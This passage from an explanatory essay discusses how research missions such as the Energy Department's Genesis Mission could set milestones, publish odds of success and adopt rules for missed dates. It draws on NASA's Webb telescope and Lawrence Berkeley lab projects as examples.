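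Funding is uncertain too. Early in the year the mission's director, Darío Gil, declined to give its total cost but described himself as "responsible and accountable" for its success, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). In November he said a lack of money was limiting the work. By then both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A Senate committee proposed up to about $468 million for work related to the mission. Gil also disputes reports that his office was diverting money from other research, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

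Staged dates are most useful if an early stage tests the most doubtful part of the plan. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes how investors use prototypes to judge a project cheaply before paying for the rest. Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a 40% chance of working and would be worth $200 million if it did. On average it would lose $20 million. If a $10 million prototype could reliably show whether the idea works, the investor could stop after a failure and would gain $30 million on average. None of the Genesis dates provides this kind of early test of whether AI can double scientific productivity. Leike's mid-2025 milestone for alignment techniques at OpenAI came closer to such a test.

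Milestones take time to set and can discourage people. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a project to connect scientific instruments to supercomputers missed many of its first milestones within six months. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) describes how the team became more comfortable with changing milestones and dropped one part of the project, a scheduling simulator that had proved unworkable. This was probably better than sticking to a bad plan. But if a team can change its milestones whenever it likes, outsiders cannot use them to hold it to account. The team could mostly solve this by publishing each old milestone beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

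### Giving the odds

An official could also publish the chance of success by several dates. Suppose, in the simple model used for the AIDS vaccine, that an approach has an 80% chance of being workable and that success would take ten years on average. The official could announce a 31% chance of success within five years, 51% within ten and 69% within twenty. This would make clear that nobody had promised a result and that the approach might never work.

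The odds would be hard to check. If an official gives a 70% chance and the mission fails, the estimate may still have been right. A miss does provide some evidence, because it is three and a half times as likely if the true chance was 30% as if it was 80%. But judging a forecaster properly takes many forecasts, and most officials announce only one or two missions. Officials who want to avoid blame could also state odds so low that no miss would embarrass them.

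NASA has used odds of this kind since 2009, when it began to plan major projects so that they usually had a 70% chance of meeting both their budget and their schedule. The James Webb Space Telescope was already in trouble by then. A new plan in 2011 gave it a 66% chance of launching by October 2018 within its new budget, but it launched in December 2021. Missing a date with those odds is not surprising, but a delay of more than three years suggests that the estimate left out some important risks.

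Odds are more useful alongside a rule, set in advance, for what happens after a missed date. US law sets such a rule for NASA, which must tell Congress if a major project is going to be at least six months late or cost more than 15% above plan. If the cost rises by more than 30%, NASA has to stop spending on the project 18 months later unless Congress votes to continue. The Webb telescope passed the 30% threshold, and in 2011 a House committee proposed cancelling it. Congress kept the telescope but capped its development cost at $8 billion, a limit NASA later exceeded.

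A research mission could have a similar rule for dates. For example, if it missed a milestone, outside experts would have six months to publish new odds, and funding would end after another year unless Congress or the company's board voted to renew it. The reviews would cost money and take researchers' time, and an unlucky team might lose its funding just before a breakthrough. The sponsor could also ignore the rule, as sponsors often ignore deadlines, but it would have to do so in public.

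Stating honest odds may raise less money. Quinn's advertisement would have been more accurate if it had offered a small chance of conquering cancer by 1976 and a better one by 2000, but Lasker would probably not have paid for a full page in the New York Times to say that.
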